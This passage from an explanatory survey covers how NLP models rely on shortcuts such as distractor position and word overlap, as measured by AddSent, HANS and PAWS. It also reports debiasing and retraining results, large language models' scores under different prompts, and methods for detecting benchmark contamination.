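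Random placement seems to have mattered more than varied answers. When the training distractors always came first, the model scored 79.8 on distractors at the front but 60.2 on those at the end. When they always came last, it scored 52.0 on distractors at the front and 79.5 on those at the end. A model trained with random placement but the old fixed list of fake answers still scored 73.7 on AddSentMod.

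Wang and Bansal also gave the model information about synonyms and antonyms from a dictionary database, because AddSent often swaps a word for its opposite. This made little difference to a model trained on SQuAD alone, but it raised the score of the model trained on varied distractors from 77.0 to 78.9. The information apparently helped only when the training data contained enough distractors for the model to learn how to use it. About a third of the improved model's remaining errors were answers from the added sentence, and most of the others were on questions it also got wrong without a distractor.

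This is an improvement, although all the distractors in these tests closely resemble the ones used in training. The results show that the model no longer depended on position or particular names, but not how it would handle a distractor built in a different way.

The number of distractors can also matter. In *Power in Numbers*, Marcus (2024) repeated the experiment with ELECTRA-Small, a newer pretrained model, and had GPT-3.5 write five distractors for each question. Adding one distractor to the end of the paragraph cut the model's F1 score from 83.9 to about 29. This drop somewhat overstates the problem because some distractors were unfair. For example, one compared committees in the Scottish Parliament to elephants, which is absurd but does answer the question.

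After training with one distractor at the end, ELECTRA-Small scored 84.2 on tests of the same form. It scored 34.4 on tests with two distractors at the end and 24.1 on tests with one at the front, and the 24.1 was worse than before the extra training. Models trained with four or five distractors at the end did better, scoring above 75 with zero to five at the end and above 70 with two or more at the front.

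However, a single distractor at the front still brought them below 40. Marcus could not explain this exception. The models may have learned to reject sentences at the end and groups of sentences with the same form, neither of which describes a lone distractor at the front.

### Retraining on HANS-like pairs

McCoy and colleagues tried the same remedy for word overlap. They made 30,000 new pairs with HANS's thirty templates, checked that none of them appeared in HANS, and added them to MNLI's training data. After retraining, BERT was essentially perfect on all six parts of HANS, ESIM scored at least 99%, and SPINN scored at least 90%. The Decomposable Attention model, which ignores word order, still scored only 26% on the non-entailment items for lexical overlap. BERT's and ESIM's scores on MNLI did not drop, but the other two models lost 3 to 6 points.

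These results prove that BERT and ESIM can learn to give the right labels, but the models might simply have learned thirty templates. McCoy and colleagues therefore ran five more experiments, leaving six of the thirty templates out of the added data each time and testing the models on those six. BERT's accuracies on some of the withheld templates, in percent, varied widely:

| Withheld template | Correct label | MNLI only | With the other HANS-like pairs |
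|---|---|---|---|
| Subject-object swap | Non-entailment | 0 | 100 |
| Relative clause on the subject | Non-entailment | 1 | 93 |
| Clause after an adverb like "probably" | Non-entailment | 8 | 84 |
| Clause after an adverb like "certainly" | Entailment | 100 | 96 |
| Clause after "unless" or "if" | Non-entailment | 50 | 100 |
| Clause after "because" | Entailment | 100 | 3 |
| Passive premise, roles preserved | Entailment | 100 | 0 |
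| Passive premise, roles reversed | Non-entailment | 0 | 0 |

The most encouraging result is that BERT separated "probably" from "certainly" well, even though the added data included neither adverb template. It must have used what it had already learned about these words, once it had been trained on other examples in which a clause inside the premise need not be true.

BERT scored perfectly on the "unless" items, but it went from accepting nearly all the valid conclusions in the "because" items to rejecting 97% of them. It now treated the clauses after both words as false or unproven, so the perfect score is weak evidence that it understood "unless".

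BERT did worse on passive sentences. In one type of pair, the premise is a sentence like "The tourists were helped by the judge" and the hypothesis is "The judge helped the tourists", which follows. BERT had always got such pairs right, but when they were withheld from the added data, its score on them dropped to 0%. The added data still contained passive premises paired with hypotheses that reversed the roles, such as "The tourists helped the judge", all labelled non-entailment. McCoy and colleagues suggest that BERT had learned to answer "non-entailment" to every passive premise. When they withheld the reversed pairs instead and kept the valid ones, BERT scored 0% on the reversed pairs. In both cases, its answers fit a rule based on the form of the sentence, the same kind of failure that Jia and Liang had found with the last sentence of a paragraph.

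The result was somewhat better on an outside dataset, whose items compare two things using the same words in a different order, such as a claim that the cat is not nastier than the dog followed by a claim that the dog is not nastier than the cat. HANS contains no comparisons and uses a different vocabulary. With the HANS-like training data, BERT's accuracy on pairs where the conclusion does not follow rose from 28% to 73% for short sentences and from 26% to 33% for long ones. It still got all the valid conclusions right, so it wasn't just answering no more often. McCoy and colleagues think short sentences benefited more because most HANS sentences are short.

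### Training a model to look past a known cue

Writing new examples takes work, and they can introduce new cues. Debiasing methods instead change how a model learns from the data it already has. One of the best known is the *product of experts*, which trains the main model alongside a simpler model that handles the shortcut. For NLI it works as follows:

1. Researchers train a "bias-only" model that sees only the suspected cues, such as the amount of word overlap or a negation in the hypothesis. It gives each label $y$ a probability $p_b(y \mid x)$.
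2. The main model reads the whole pair $x$ and gives its own probability, $p_m(y \mid x)$.
3. During training, the procedure multiplies the two probabilities for each label and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{p_b(y \mid x)\, p_m(y \mid x)}{\sum_{y'} p_b(y' \mid x)\, p_m(y' \mid x)}$$

4. The procedure calculates the loss from this combined prediction and adjusts the main model to reduce it.
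5. After training, researchers discard the bias-only model and use the main model alone.

The MNLI counts show why this helps. If the model gives "entailment" a probability of $p$, each entailment pair raises the model's score for that label by an amount proportional to $1 - p$, and each other pair lowers it by an amount proportional to $p$. In ordinary training, a model that starts undecided among the three labels has $p = 1/3$. The 2,158 supporting pairs then raise the score by a total proportional to $2{,}158 \times 2/3$, or about 1,439, while the 261 exceptions lower it by a total proportional to only 87, so the model quickly learns that overlap means entailment.

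Now suppose the bias-only model already gives "entailment" a probability of 89% for these pairs. The main model still gives every label the same probability, so the combined probability is also 89%. The supporting pairs push up with a total of $2{,}158 \times 0.11$, or 237, and the exceptions push down with a total of $261 \times 0.89$, or 232. The two nearly cancel, so training barely pushes the main model toward the overlap rule. The main model can reduce the loss further only by learning features that distinguish the exceptions from the other pairs.

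The method needs someone to identify the cues first, and *UNMASK* automated this step. It had GPT-4o propose surface patterns from 5,000 MNLI pairs and write each one as a short test that a computer could run. A statistical filter kept ten patterns that predicted a label, including three versions of word overlap. GPT-4o then rewrote pairs to remove a pattern without changing the correct label, and *UNMASK* measured whether the tested model became less confident in the label that the pattern predicted.

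BERT relied on nine of the ten patterns and RoBERTa on six. Neither clearly relied on the tenth, which combines "always" or "every" in the premise with "never" or "no" in the hypothesis, even though it is strongly associated with contradiction in the data. Only 27 rewritten pairs tested that pattern, so the test could have missed a small effect.

The researchers then compared several debiasing methods. The best on HANS was a weighted product of experts, which also gives more weight to rare combinations of pattern and label. These are the average accuracies over three random seeds, in percent:

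| Model and training | Overlap, non-entailment | Subsequence, non-entailment | Constituent, non-entailment | All of HANS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, ordinary | 9.5 | 1.4 | 5.3 | 52.4 |
| BERT, product of experts | 54.3 | 15.3 | 29.0 | 63.8 |
| BERT, weighted version | 55.5 | 19.3 | 34.7 | 65.0 |
| RoBERTa, ordinary | 80.5 | 30.2 | 40.7 | 74.5 |
| RoBERTa, product of experts | 88.4 | 36.4 | 52.0 | 78.0 |
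| RoBERTa, weighted version | 90.2 | 39.8 | 55.2 | 78.6 |

Accuracy on the entailment items stayed above 97%, so the gains did not come from answering "non-entailment" more often in general. By contrast, another method, LEACE, raised RoBERTa's scores on all three kinds of non-entailment item but lowered its accuracy on the entailment items to 59%. LEACE erases information about the cues from the model's internal representations.

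Much of the problem remains. Even with the weighted method, RoBERTa wrongly accepts about 60% of the invalid subsequence conclusions and BERT about 80%. BERT's overlap score also has a standard deviation of more than 18 points across seeds, so chance still affects the score after debiasing. When the researchers repeated their rewriting test on BERT after ordinary product-of-experts training, the patterns' average effect on its confidence had fallen by only about half.

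Better pretraining raised HANS scores more than debiasing did. RoBERTa with ordinary training beat the best debiased BERT by almost ten points. It had no such advantage in judging whether online comments are toxic. Comments that mention certain groups of people are more often toxic in the training data, and models learn to use the mention itself as a cue. With ordinary training, RoBERTa's accuracy was 55.7% and BERT's was 59.0% on the combination of group and label that each model handled worst.

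The ranking of the methods changed too. Product of experts raised BERT's score on the toxicity task to 66.0%, but retraining only the model's final layer on a balanced set of examples raised it to 71.8%. On HANS, retraining the final layer had been no better than ordinary training. All the methods that use the ten patterns are limited by the automated search, which can find only cues that a short program can detect and would miss a shortcut based on a text's topic or style.

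## Do large models pass the original tests?

RoBERTa's lead over BERT on HANS suggested that more pretraining might make models rely less on shortcuts, without any special training. Researchers have since tested much stronger models on AddSent and HANS. Scores on AddSent have risen to roughly the human level. On HANS, large models mostly get the lexical overlap items right, but several still fail many of the subsequence and constituent items. The same model's HANS score can also vary widely between studies.

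### AddSent after better pretraining

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Toward Adversarial Training on Contextualized Language Representation*, tested BERT-base and DeBERTa-large, a larger pretrained model from 2020. They were studying a method of extra pretraining that makes small changes to the numbers a model uses to represent words, and the method involves no distractor sentences. These are their F1 scores, with the 2017 average for comparison:

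| Reader | AddSent | AddOneSent |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the sixteen systems of 2017 | 36.4 | 46.6 |
| BERT-base | 65.7 | 74.3 |
| BERT-base, extra pretraining | 69.5 | 76.5 |
| DeBERTa-large | 86.5 | 89.1 |
| DeBERTa-large, extra pretraining | 87.3 | 90.2 |

Replacing BERT-base with DeBERTa-large raised the AddSent score by 20.8 points, while the extra pretraining added 3.8 points to BERT's score and 0.8 to DeBERTa's. The choice of pretrained model mattered far more than the extra pretraining, just as it had mattered far more than the debiasing method on HANS.

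DeBERTa's AddSent score is higher than the 79.5 that people scored in 2017, but the two are comparable only if they came from the same items and were calculated the same way. Jia and Liang kept the worst result for each question. A plain average over all the versions would be higher, as would an average that included more unaltered paragraphs. Jia's thesis reports that BERT was more than 18 points behind people, which means it scored about 61 at most, whereas Wu and colleagues' BERT scored 65.7. The difference may come from the scoring or the version of BERT. It is small compared with the 50 points between DeBERTa and the 2017 model average, but it is more than half of DeBERTa's apparent lead over people.

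All of these systems copy their answer from the paragraph. A prompted model often replies in a sentence, so its F1 score depends on how it words the answer as well as whether the answer is right. If the correct answer is "Prague" and the model writes "Tesla moved to Prague in 1880", its recall is 1 but its precision is 1/6, which gives an F1 score of 29 out of 100. To test a prompted model fairly, researchers have to ask for the shortest answer or change the scoring, which makes the result harder to compare with the old ones. DeBERTa's score is therefore good evidence about fine-tuned reading models but only indirect evidence about the chatbots of 2025 and 2026.

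### Two sets of scores for GPT-4

HANS suits prompted models better because the answer is only a label. Two studies used it to test GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023. *In-context Learning Generalizes, But Not Always Robustly* (Mueller, Webson and colleagues, 2023) put eight labelled MNLI pairs in the prompt, then asked about a HANS pair in the form "Is it definitely true that the lawyer advised the actor?" It used 100 items for each combination of heuristic and label. *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?* (Yuan, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) built Shortcut Suite, a larger collection that includes 3,000 HANS items per heuristic, divided equally among labels and templates. It tested prompts with no examples and with three MNLI examples, each with and without an instruction to reason step by step.

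These are GPT-4's accuracies in percent, in the order overlap, subsequence and constituent, with the original BERT result in the last row:

| Study and prompt | Entailment items | Non-entailment items |
|---|---|---|
| Mueller and colleagues, eight examples | 94 / 100 / 98 | 94 / 48 / 49 |
| Mueller and colleagues, eight examples with reasoning | 98 / 96 / 98 | 92 / 46 / 35 |
| Yuan and colleagues, no examples | 96.7 / 95.8 / 96.7 | 100.0 / 73.5 / 80.0 |
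| Yuan and colleagues, three examples | 96.7 / 91.3 / 94.0 | 99.3 / 71.3 / 92.0 |
| Yuan and colleagues, no examples, step by step | 94.0 / 98.0 / 96.0 | 100.0 / 61.3 / 94.0 |
| Yuan and colleagues, three examples, step by step | 95.3 / 94.7 / 95.3 | 100.0 / 66.0 / 88.0 |
| BERT fine-tuned on MNLI (2019) | 95 / 99 / 98 | 16 / 4 / 16 |

GPT-4 had clearly outgrown the word-overlap rule, the broadest of the three. It rejected at least 92% of the invalid overlap items, compared with BERT's 16%. It accepted invalid subsequence and constituent hypotheses, which appear word for word in the premise, much more often than invalid overlap hypotheses.

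The studies disagree about how often this happened. GPT-4 got 48% of subsequence items right in one study and 73.5% in the other, and 49% and 80% of constituent items. If the items were independent, small samples would not explain gaps this large, since the standard error for 100 items at 48% accuracy is $\sqrt{0.48 \times 0.52 / 100}$, or about 5 points. But HANS items are not really independent. Each of these scores covers only five templates, so a model that changes its answer to one whole template moves its score by 20 points, and a small change in the prompt can have a large effect.

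The MNLI examples are probably not the main cause either. When Yuan and colleagues added three of them, GPT-4's subsequence score barely changed and its constituent score rose. The answer options are a more likely cause. Mueller and colleagues asked for yes or no, whereas Yuan and colleagues' printed prompt offers entailment, contradiction and neutral, and counts either of the last two as correct on a non-entailment item. The word "definitely" should have made GPT-4 stricter in the first study, yet the model accepted more invalid conclusions there. OpenAI also updated GPT-4 over time, and Mueller and colleagues used the March 2023 version. Neither study varied these factors one at a time, so the cause remains uncertain.

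A prompted model's HANS score depends on both the model and the prompt, and the differences can be large. In Mueller and colleagues' study, the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, an open model from Meta, got 99% of the invalid overlap items right when given eight MNLI examples and a yes-or-no question. In Yuan and colleagues' study, the version tuned for chat got 3.6% right with three MNLI examples.

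GPT-4's errors also do not seem to come from an inability to find the main clause. Mueller and colleagues had it turn statements into questions, such as "My zebras that have admired the newt haven't observed the peacocks." The correct question begins with "Haven't", from the main clause. The worked examples in the prompt also fit a simpler rule, moving the first auxiliary verb, which here wrongly gives "Have". GPT-4 chose the right word 97% of the time when the examples laid out the grammar as Python code. This resembles McCoy and colleagues' conclusion that BERT can have grammatical knowledge and not apply it to inference.

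### Does the model distinguish the two kinds of item?

A high score on non-entailment items can simply mean that a model likes to say no. If $E$ is its accuracy on the entailment items and $N$ its accuracy on the others, a simple check is

$$M = E + N - 100$$

A model that answers yes to 80% of all items, regardless of their meaning, has $E = 80$, $N = 20$ and $M = 0$. A perfect reader has $M = 100$. The original BERT had an $M$ of about 9. Without reasoning, GPT-4 had an $M$ of about 61 in Mueller and colleagues' study and 81 in Yuan and colleagues' study.

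The next table averages Yuan and colleagues' scores over the three heuristics. Each cell gives $E$ and then $N$, and "B" stands for billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model:

| Model | No examples | Three MNLI examples | No examples, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 Chat, 7B | 70 / 37 | 59 / 56 | 66 / 41 |
| Llama 2 Chat, 13B | 98 / 16 | 92 / 24 | 55 / 58 |
| Llama 2 Chat, 70B | 69 / 43 | 100 / 3 | 72 / 47 |
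| Llama 3 Instruct, 8B | 84 / 59 | – | 59 / 80 |
| Llama 3 Instruct, 70B | 93 / 49 | – | 74 / 76 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 65 / 61 | 94 / 24 | 73 / 57 |
| GPT-4 | 96 / 85 | 94 / 88 | 96 / 85 |

Yuan and colleagues conclude that larger models are more likely to use shortcuts when they answer without reasoning. The Llama 2 scores with three examples fit this conclusion, with accuracy on the non-entailment items falling from 56% to 24% to 3% as the models grow. Without examples, however, the 70B model did slightly better than the 7B one, and none of the three Llama 2 models distinguished the two kinds of item much. The larger Llama 3 model rejected fewer invalid conclusions than the smaller one but accepted more valid ones, so their $M$ scores are almost equal, at 42 and 43. It was more inclined to say yes but about as good at telling the items apart. These figures fit better with Mueller and colleagues'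 conclusion that size alone does not determine how well a model does.

Examples from MNLI raised GPT-3.5's accuracy on ordinary MNLI pairs from 56.7% to 61.7%, but lowered its accuracy on HANS's non-entailment items from 61% to 24%. The examples are very unlikely to have taught it the overlap rule, because full overlap is so rare in MNLI that three random pairs have only about a 2% chance of including one. They may have made the model more likely to answer "entailment" in general, or led it to apply MNLI's looser standard for entailment.

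When Yuan and colleagues used HANS's own items as examples instead, GPT-3.5 got 83% of the entailment items and 61% of the non-entailment items right. They say this was still worse than giving no examples, which is true of the non-entailment items for two of the heuristics. But $M$, which counts both labels, rose from 26 to 44, so these examples helped overall.

### When reasoning helps and when it hurts

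Yuan and colleagues also report that step-by-step reasoning notably reduces the use of shortcuts. In one of their main examples, Llama 2 13B's accuracy on invalid constituent items rose from 0.8% to 41.7%, but its accuracy on valid ones fell from 95.9% to 53.9%. The two scores add up to about 97% before and 96% after, close to the 100% expected from guessing, so the model went from almost always answering yes to answering roughly at random.

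Other gains are real. With reasoning, GPT-4 rejected 94% of the invalid constituent items instead of 80%, and still accepted nearly all the valid ones. The larger Llama 3 model's $M$ rose from 42 to 50. But GPT-4's accuracy on invalid subsequence items fell from 73.5% to 61.3%. Its average accuracy over all of HANS stayed at about 90% with all four kinds of prompt, and only the kinds of items it got wrong changed.

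Mueller and colleagues found that reasoning usually lowered accuracy on the non-entailment items. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 49% to 35% on constituents. An older model, GPT-3.5's text-davinci-003, fell from 50% to 34% on subsequences and from 61% to 11% on constituents, while accepting every valid conclusion. The GPT-3 model they tested rejected 76% to 86% of the invalid conclusions without reasoning, depending on the heuristic, but only 0% to 6% with it. One exception was Flan-PaLM, a Google model, which improved from 78% to 96% on invalid overlap items without losing accuracy on the valid ones.

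Yuan and colleagues' prompt had no examples and left the reasoning steps to the model, while Mueller and colleagues wrote examples in which the reasoning names the grammatical role of various words and then gives the answer. In one example, the reasoning is that "regulations" is the agent and "emissions" the object in both sentences, so the answer is "Yes". A model that imitates this may look for matching words and treat the matches as support, which is the wrong approach for HANS.

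With Mueller and colleagues' reasoning prompt, GPT-3.5 Turbo got only 8% of the entailment items and 9% of the others right, but shortcuts probably don't explain these low scores. A model that consistently chose one label would do well on one half of the test, so most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's replies were probably not usable answers.

The written reasoning sometimes shows where a model went wrong. Given the premise "The manager near the professor recommended the bankers", Google's Gemini-Pro wrote that the hypothesis that the professor recommended them restates the same idea. In another case from Yuan and colleagues, a model took "The doctors that believed the managers introduced the bankers" to mean that some doctors believed that the managers had introduced the bankers. People might make this second mistake too, because the sentence briefly seems to mean that, but the first mistake is harder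 to excuse.

These experiments prompted models to reason by giving them an instruction or an example. They did not test later models that are trained extensively to produce long chains of reasoning before answering, so the gains and losses may not carry over to those models.

### Filler phrases and swapped words

Shortcut Suite also reuses Naik and colleagues' method of adding statements that are always true. When Yuan and colleagues ended each MNLI hypothesis with a phrase such as "and green is not red", GPT-4's accuracy fell from 85.6% to 54.3%. It predicted "contradiction" more often, which suggests it treated the negation as a cue. Filler without a negation, such as "and red is red" repeated five times, lowered its score to 67.4%. Reasoning raised the two scores to 58.3% and 75.2%, still well below its score on ordinary pairs. Naik and colleagues' best model of 2018 fell to about 48%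 in similar tests that used different filler and a different set of pairs.

GPT-4's score fell to 70.0% when another language model rewrote the premises in the style of the Bible. This result is less informative, because the rewriting may have changed what some premises meant.

On PAWS, the paraphrase test with swapped words, GPT-4 scored 64.2% without examples and GPT-3.5 scored 74.3%. Gemini-Pro scored 47.4%, and the five open models all scored between 49% and 52%, which suggests that the open models could hardly tell which pairs were paraphrases. GPT-4 had scored only 73.7% on ordinary Quora questions, perhaps because "duplicate question" is a loose notion and GPT-4 disagreed with the labels. Its score therefore fell by about 10 points with the swapped words. The score of BERT trained on Quora had fallen by 57 points, although the two studies may not have used the same selection of PAWS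 pairs.

### Llama 3.1, GPT-4o and later models

In *Lost in Inference* (2024), Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues tested six models without chat or instruction training, including Llama 3.1 405B, on all 30,000 HANS pairs. The models did rather poorly with no examples. One example improved their scores markedly, and the gains levelled off at around ten. These models are trained only to continue text, so without an example they may fail because they do not recognise the task. But Madaan and colleagues drew the examples from the benchmarks themselves, so the HANS examples showed the models the kind of misleading sentence pairs used in the test. The improvement resembles Yuan and colleagues' result with GPT-3.5 and HANS examples, and it could come from better reading or from a hint about the test.

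They also trained two Llama-style models from scratch and tested them along the way with four examples in the prompt. After two trillion tokens, or pieces of text, the 8B model was still no better than chance on HANS, MNLI and SNLI. The 70B model soon outperformed it on most of the benchmarks. The released 8B model had more training and did better, so they concluded that the skill appears late in the training of a small model.

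Some of the remaining errors on such tests are not reading failures. Madaan and colleagues read 40 of the MNLI pairs that Llama 3.1 405B got wrong and found some room for interpretation in all of them. In one, the premise is that you could annex Cuba "but they wouldn't like that a bit", and the hypothesis is that annexing Cuba is a great idea. The MNLI label is contradiction, but the model answered neutral, as did 31 of 100 people. Most HANS labels follow from grammar, so errors there are harder to attribute to ambiguity. ANLI, whose writers tried to fool the models of 2019, also remained difficult. None of the six models scored above 70% on its third round, although the larger ones did far better than a fine-tuned BERT.

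In *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (Min, Yang and Wein, 2025), OpenAI's GPT-4o (2024) scored 91% on MNLI and 82% on HANS without any examples in the prompt. Adding five examples did not change the HANS score. In the same study, BERT fine-tuned on MNLI scored 52% on HANS and answered "entailment" to 94.7% of the pairs. GPT-4o had to answer yes or no, as did GPT-4 in Mueller and colleagues' study, where GPT-4 scored about 80% overall. Yuan and colleagues reported about 90% for GPT-4. These results fit the suspicion that the answer options affect the score, though the models and samples also differ.

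The 82% covers both labels, but another of their experiments gives a rough idea of how it divides. When Min, Yang and Wein added a diagram-like description of each sentence's meaning to the prompt, GPT-4o's HANS score rose to 87%, and it said no 1,759 times more often. Assuming they ran all 30,000 pairs, a rise of five points means about 1,500 fewer errors. Let $a$ be the reduction in wrong yes answers and $b$ the increase in wrong no answers. Then

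$$a + b = 1{,}759, \qquad a - b \approx 1{,}500$$

so $a$ is about 1,630. With the plain prompt, GPT-4o must therefore have wrongly accepted at least that many of the 15,000 invalid conclusions, or about 11%. If all of its errors were of this kind, the figure would be 36%. Its accuracy on the non-entailment items was thus somewhere between about 64% and 89%, which is far above BERT's but short of a clean pass. The descriptions did not make GPT-4o a better reader in general, since its MNLI score fell from 91% to 75% as it rejected many valid conclusions.

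These results are for models that are old by late 2026. Newer scores are scarce, partly because developers rarely report such tests. Madaan and colleagues noted in 2024 that, of all the big model releases, only GPT-3's had included a score on an NLI benchmark. HANS and PAWS are still in use, for example in *SkillPoison* (2026), a security study. But GPT-4's 48% on subsequences is not a reliable guide to today's leading models, which are much stronger and may well get nearly everything right. It is unclear whether they still accept hypotheses that appear word for word in the premise, and whether their answers still change with the wording of the prompt. Even if a model scored perfectly, researchers would need to check that it had not learned the published templates.

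*On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (Rizwan, Haider and colleagues, 2026) provides some indirect evidence on more recent open models, including Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3. It tested whether a model's representation of a sentence, which is a list of numbers, was closer to that of a paraphrase than to that of a sentence with similar words but a different meaning. Shared words caused errors throughout the models' layers. Models trained specifically to compare meanings were nearly perfect when only a name changed, but even they struggled when the change was in who did what to whom. This matters for search tools that compare sentences by their representations. It does not show that the same models would fail HANS, because a model answering a question can use every word of both sentences rather than a single summary of each.

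### Does fine-tuning bring the overlap rule back?

BERT picked up the overlap rule from MNLI's training pairs, and a modern model fine-tuned on them might do the same. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training*, fine-tuned two models from 2024 on a small part of MNLI. They compared ordinary training with two ways of using written advice. One simply put the advice in front of each training item. The other, which they call CPS, trained the model towards the right label after good advice and away from it after misleading advice. None of the models saw the advice during the test. The accuracies are in percent:

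| Model | Training | MNLI, familiar genres | HANS, entailment | HANS, non-entailment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Ordinary | 92.0 | 99.9 | 39.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Advice in front | 91.7 | 98.9 | 42.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | CPS | 91.5 | 98.7 | 47.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Ordinary | 92.8 | 99.2 | 45.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Advice in front | 92.8 | 99.5 | 43.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | CPS | 92.9 | 99.0 | 50.3 |

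Both models show the same pattern as BERT, though it is less extreme. They do very well on MNLI and accept almost every valid conclusion in HANS, but they also accept at least half of the invalid ones in nearly every row. CPS helped by five to eight points.

These scores cannot show that fine-tuning caused the failures without a score for the same model before fine-tuning. The closest substitute is Yuan and colleagues' result for Llama 3 8B, a closely related model, which got 84% of the entailment items and 59% of the others right when prompted, without fine-tuning. Its overall accuracy was about 71%, compared with 70% for the fine-tuned Llama 3.1. If the two models are comparable, fine-tuning barely changed overall accuracy on HANS but made the model much more likely to answer "entailment".

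Size did not keep these models from relying on word overlap either. RoBERTa-large, a far smaller model from 2019, averaged 77.1% on HANS in Tu and colleagues' experiments, higher than both Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 after ordinary fine-tuning. But it had the advantage of training on all of MNLI, including every exception to the overlap rule, while a random subset of 5,000 pairs would contain only about three exceptions.

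Zhang and Pavlick (2025), in *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?*, varied the training data more directly. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on between 5,000 and 391,722 MNLI pairs, then trained it further on one of three kinds of pairs: original pairs, pairs generated by another copy of Llama 2, or generated pairs selected so that every entailment had full overlap and no other pair did. Accuracy on HANS's invalid overlap items fell sharply towards zero with the third kind, which shows that a model of this size readily learns to treat full overlap as a sign of entailment when the data contain no exceptions.

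The other two kinds of data had no such consistent effect. Adding original MNLI pairs sometimes raised the HANS score and sometimes lowered it, and in most settings it helped more, or did less harm, than adding machine-written pairs. Zhang and Pavlick had expected the machine-written pairs to strengthen the shortcut considerably. But they found that 92% of the machine-written full-overlap pairs were labeled entailment, compared with 90% of the original ones, so the shortcut was only slightly more reliable in the new data.

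## Did the models learn to read, or learn the published tests?

AddSent has been public since 2017 and HANS since 2019, so today's models may have been trained on their items. *Infini-gram mini* (2025), which presents a tool for searching web-sized text collections, describes four ways that benchmark questions end up in such collections. Some questions came from the web originally, some reappear in other quizzes and benchmarks, some appear as examples in papers and blog posts, and a few happen to match text that was already online.

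### How researchers look for leaked items

When the training data are available, researchers can search them for *n-grams* (runs of $n$ words or tokens) from the test. *MultiSynt/MT* (2026) describes a typical procedure, in which a program converts the test items and training documents to the same plain format, lists the n-grams of 8 to 13 tokens in the test items, and removes training text that contains any of them.

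A search for shared 13-grams misses the same content in other words, including translations. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) looked for such duplicates in the published training data of the language model Olmo 3. For example, one test item asks for a Python function that flattens a nested list, and the training data contain a differently written function that does the same job. The study found at least one duplicate for every problem in MBPP, a set of short programming tasks, and for 76% of a set of CodeForces contest problems. A 13-gram search would have removed only 0.10% of the MBPP duplicates and 6.09% of the CodeForces ones.

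Training on duplicates of some test questions can also raise scores on the others. When Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on rewritten versions of half of MuSR, a reasoning benchmark, its accuracy rose by about 20 points on both halves. The model had learned how to handle MuSR questions as well as the answers to particular ones. Its accuracy on a related benchmark did not rise, but that comparison is weak because the model started close to chance there. This kind of learning would be easy on HANS, whose 30,000 pairs come from only thirty templates.

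*SoftMatcha 2* (2026) loosens the search by accepting similar words as well as identical ones. It lists 36 test items that only the looser search flagged, including one about direct and alternating current.

Researchers without the training data can look at the probabilities that a model gives to the words of a test item. A model usually gives higher probabilities to text it was trained on, and a score called Min-K%++ measures this on the tokens that the model rates least likely. But models are trained on huge collections of text, usually in a single pass, and *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* (2025) gives this as a reason why detection is inherently hard. *Does Data Contamination Detection Work (Well) for LLMs?* (2024) reviewed 50 papers and found that methods of this general type can do no better than random guessing on pretraining text.

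A model's training data may also include the source of a test item but not the item itself. In Talman and Chatzikyriakidis's study, OLMo 3 32B had its highest Min-K%++ scores on the first two rounds of ANLI. Those rounds use passages from Wikipedia, and the high scores probably reflect training on those passages.

Another method hides a word of the test item and asks the model to guess it. This works on closed models too, but a correct guess isn't always evidence of memory, because some words are easy to guess from context. When Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tried it on datasets of sentence pairs, Qwen3.8-27B correctly guessed 43% to 70% of the hidden words, mostly by copying them from the other sentence of the pair. When they hid only words that appeared nowhere else in the item, it guessed 23% to 35%, and ANLI's words were about as easy to recover as MNLI's.

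A search that finds nothing may just have been too weak. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, give a rough formula for the smallest share of leaked items that a test can reliably detect:

$$\alpha_{\min} \approx \frac{2.486}{e\sqrt{m}}$$

Here $m$ is the number of items checked, and $e$ is the gap between the average scores of seen and unseen items, in standard deviations of the unseen ones. The constant corresponds to an 80% chance of detecting the leak and a 5% chance of a false alarm. With 400 items and a gap of half a standard deviation, $\alpha_{\min}$ is about 0.25, so the test could easily miss a leak of one item in five. Detection can be worse in practice, because Shihab and colleagues found the formula unreliable for small tests. They also cite Zarzecki and colleagues (2026), who applied detection methods to 25 models and got the right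 result in only 201 of 335 cases.

### Few traces of HANS

Madaan and colleagues checked the NLI benchmarks for overlap with the training data. For each item, they calculated the share of tokens that belong to an 8-gram found in that data, and they counted the item as contaminated if the share exceeded a threshold. They then subtracted the model's accuracy on the remaining items from its accuracy on the full test. If memory had raised the score, the difference would be positive.

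They found almost no contaminated items in HANS. At low thresholds they flagged large parts of MNLI and SNLI, probably because the premises come from public sources, but the difference in accuracy was close to zero. Almost every ANLI item shared at least one 8-gram with the training data. The difference on ANLI jumped at the lowest threshold, but they attributed this to noise because so few clean items were left.

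The search required full access to the training data, so Madaan and colleagues used the two models they had trained themselves, not the released Llama and Mistral models. The smaller one never got above chance on HANS, so the useful evidence comes from the 70-billion-parameter model. An 8-gram search could also miss copies of HANS. "The doctors visited the lawyer" has only five words, so a match would have to run from one sentence into the next, and a copy with a different layout might not match. Still, the result makes it unlikely that the larger model was simply recalling HANS pairs.

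### Deleting the nouns

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tested for memory differently, by damaging test items and checking which ones the models could still label. They tested four large models with downloadable weights (Qwen3.8-27B, Muse Glimmer 30B and two sizes of OLMo 3) and four through a cloud service (GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Mistral Large 3 and Grok 4.7). Of these eight, only Grok 4.7 reasoned before answering. They also tested RoBERTa, fine-tuned on NLI data.

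In one condition, researchers deleted every noun, which would turn "The artist and the student called the judge" into "The and the called the". In others, they shuffled the words, removed the premise or kept only the nouns and verbs. People find many of the damaged items difficult or impossible to label.

To compare models with different starting scores, they measured the share of above-chance accuracy that survives the damage:

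$$R = 100 \cdot \frac{s_{\text{pert}} - c}{s_{\text{clean}} - c}$$

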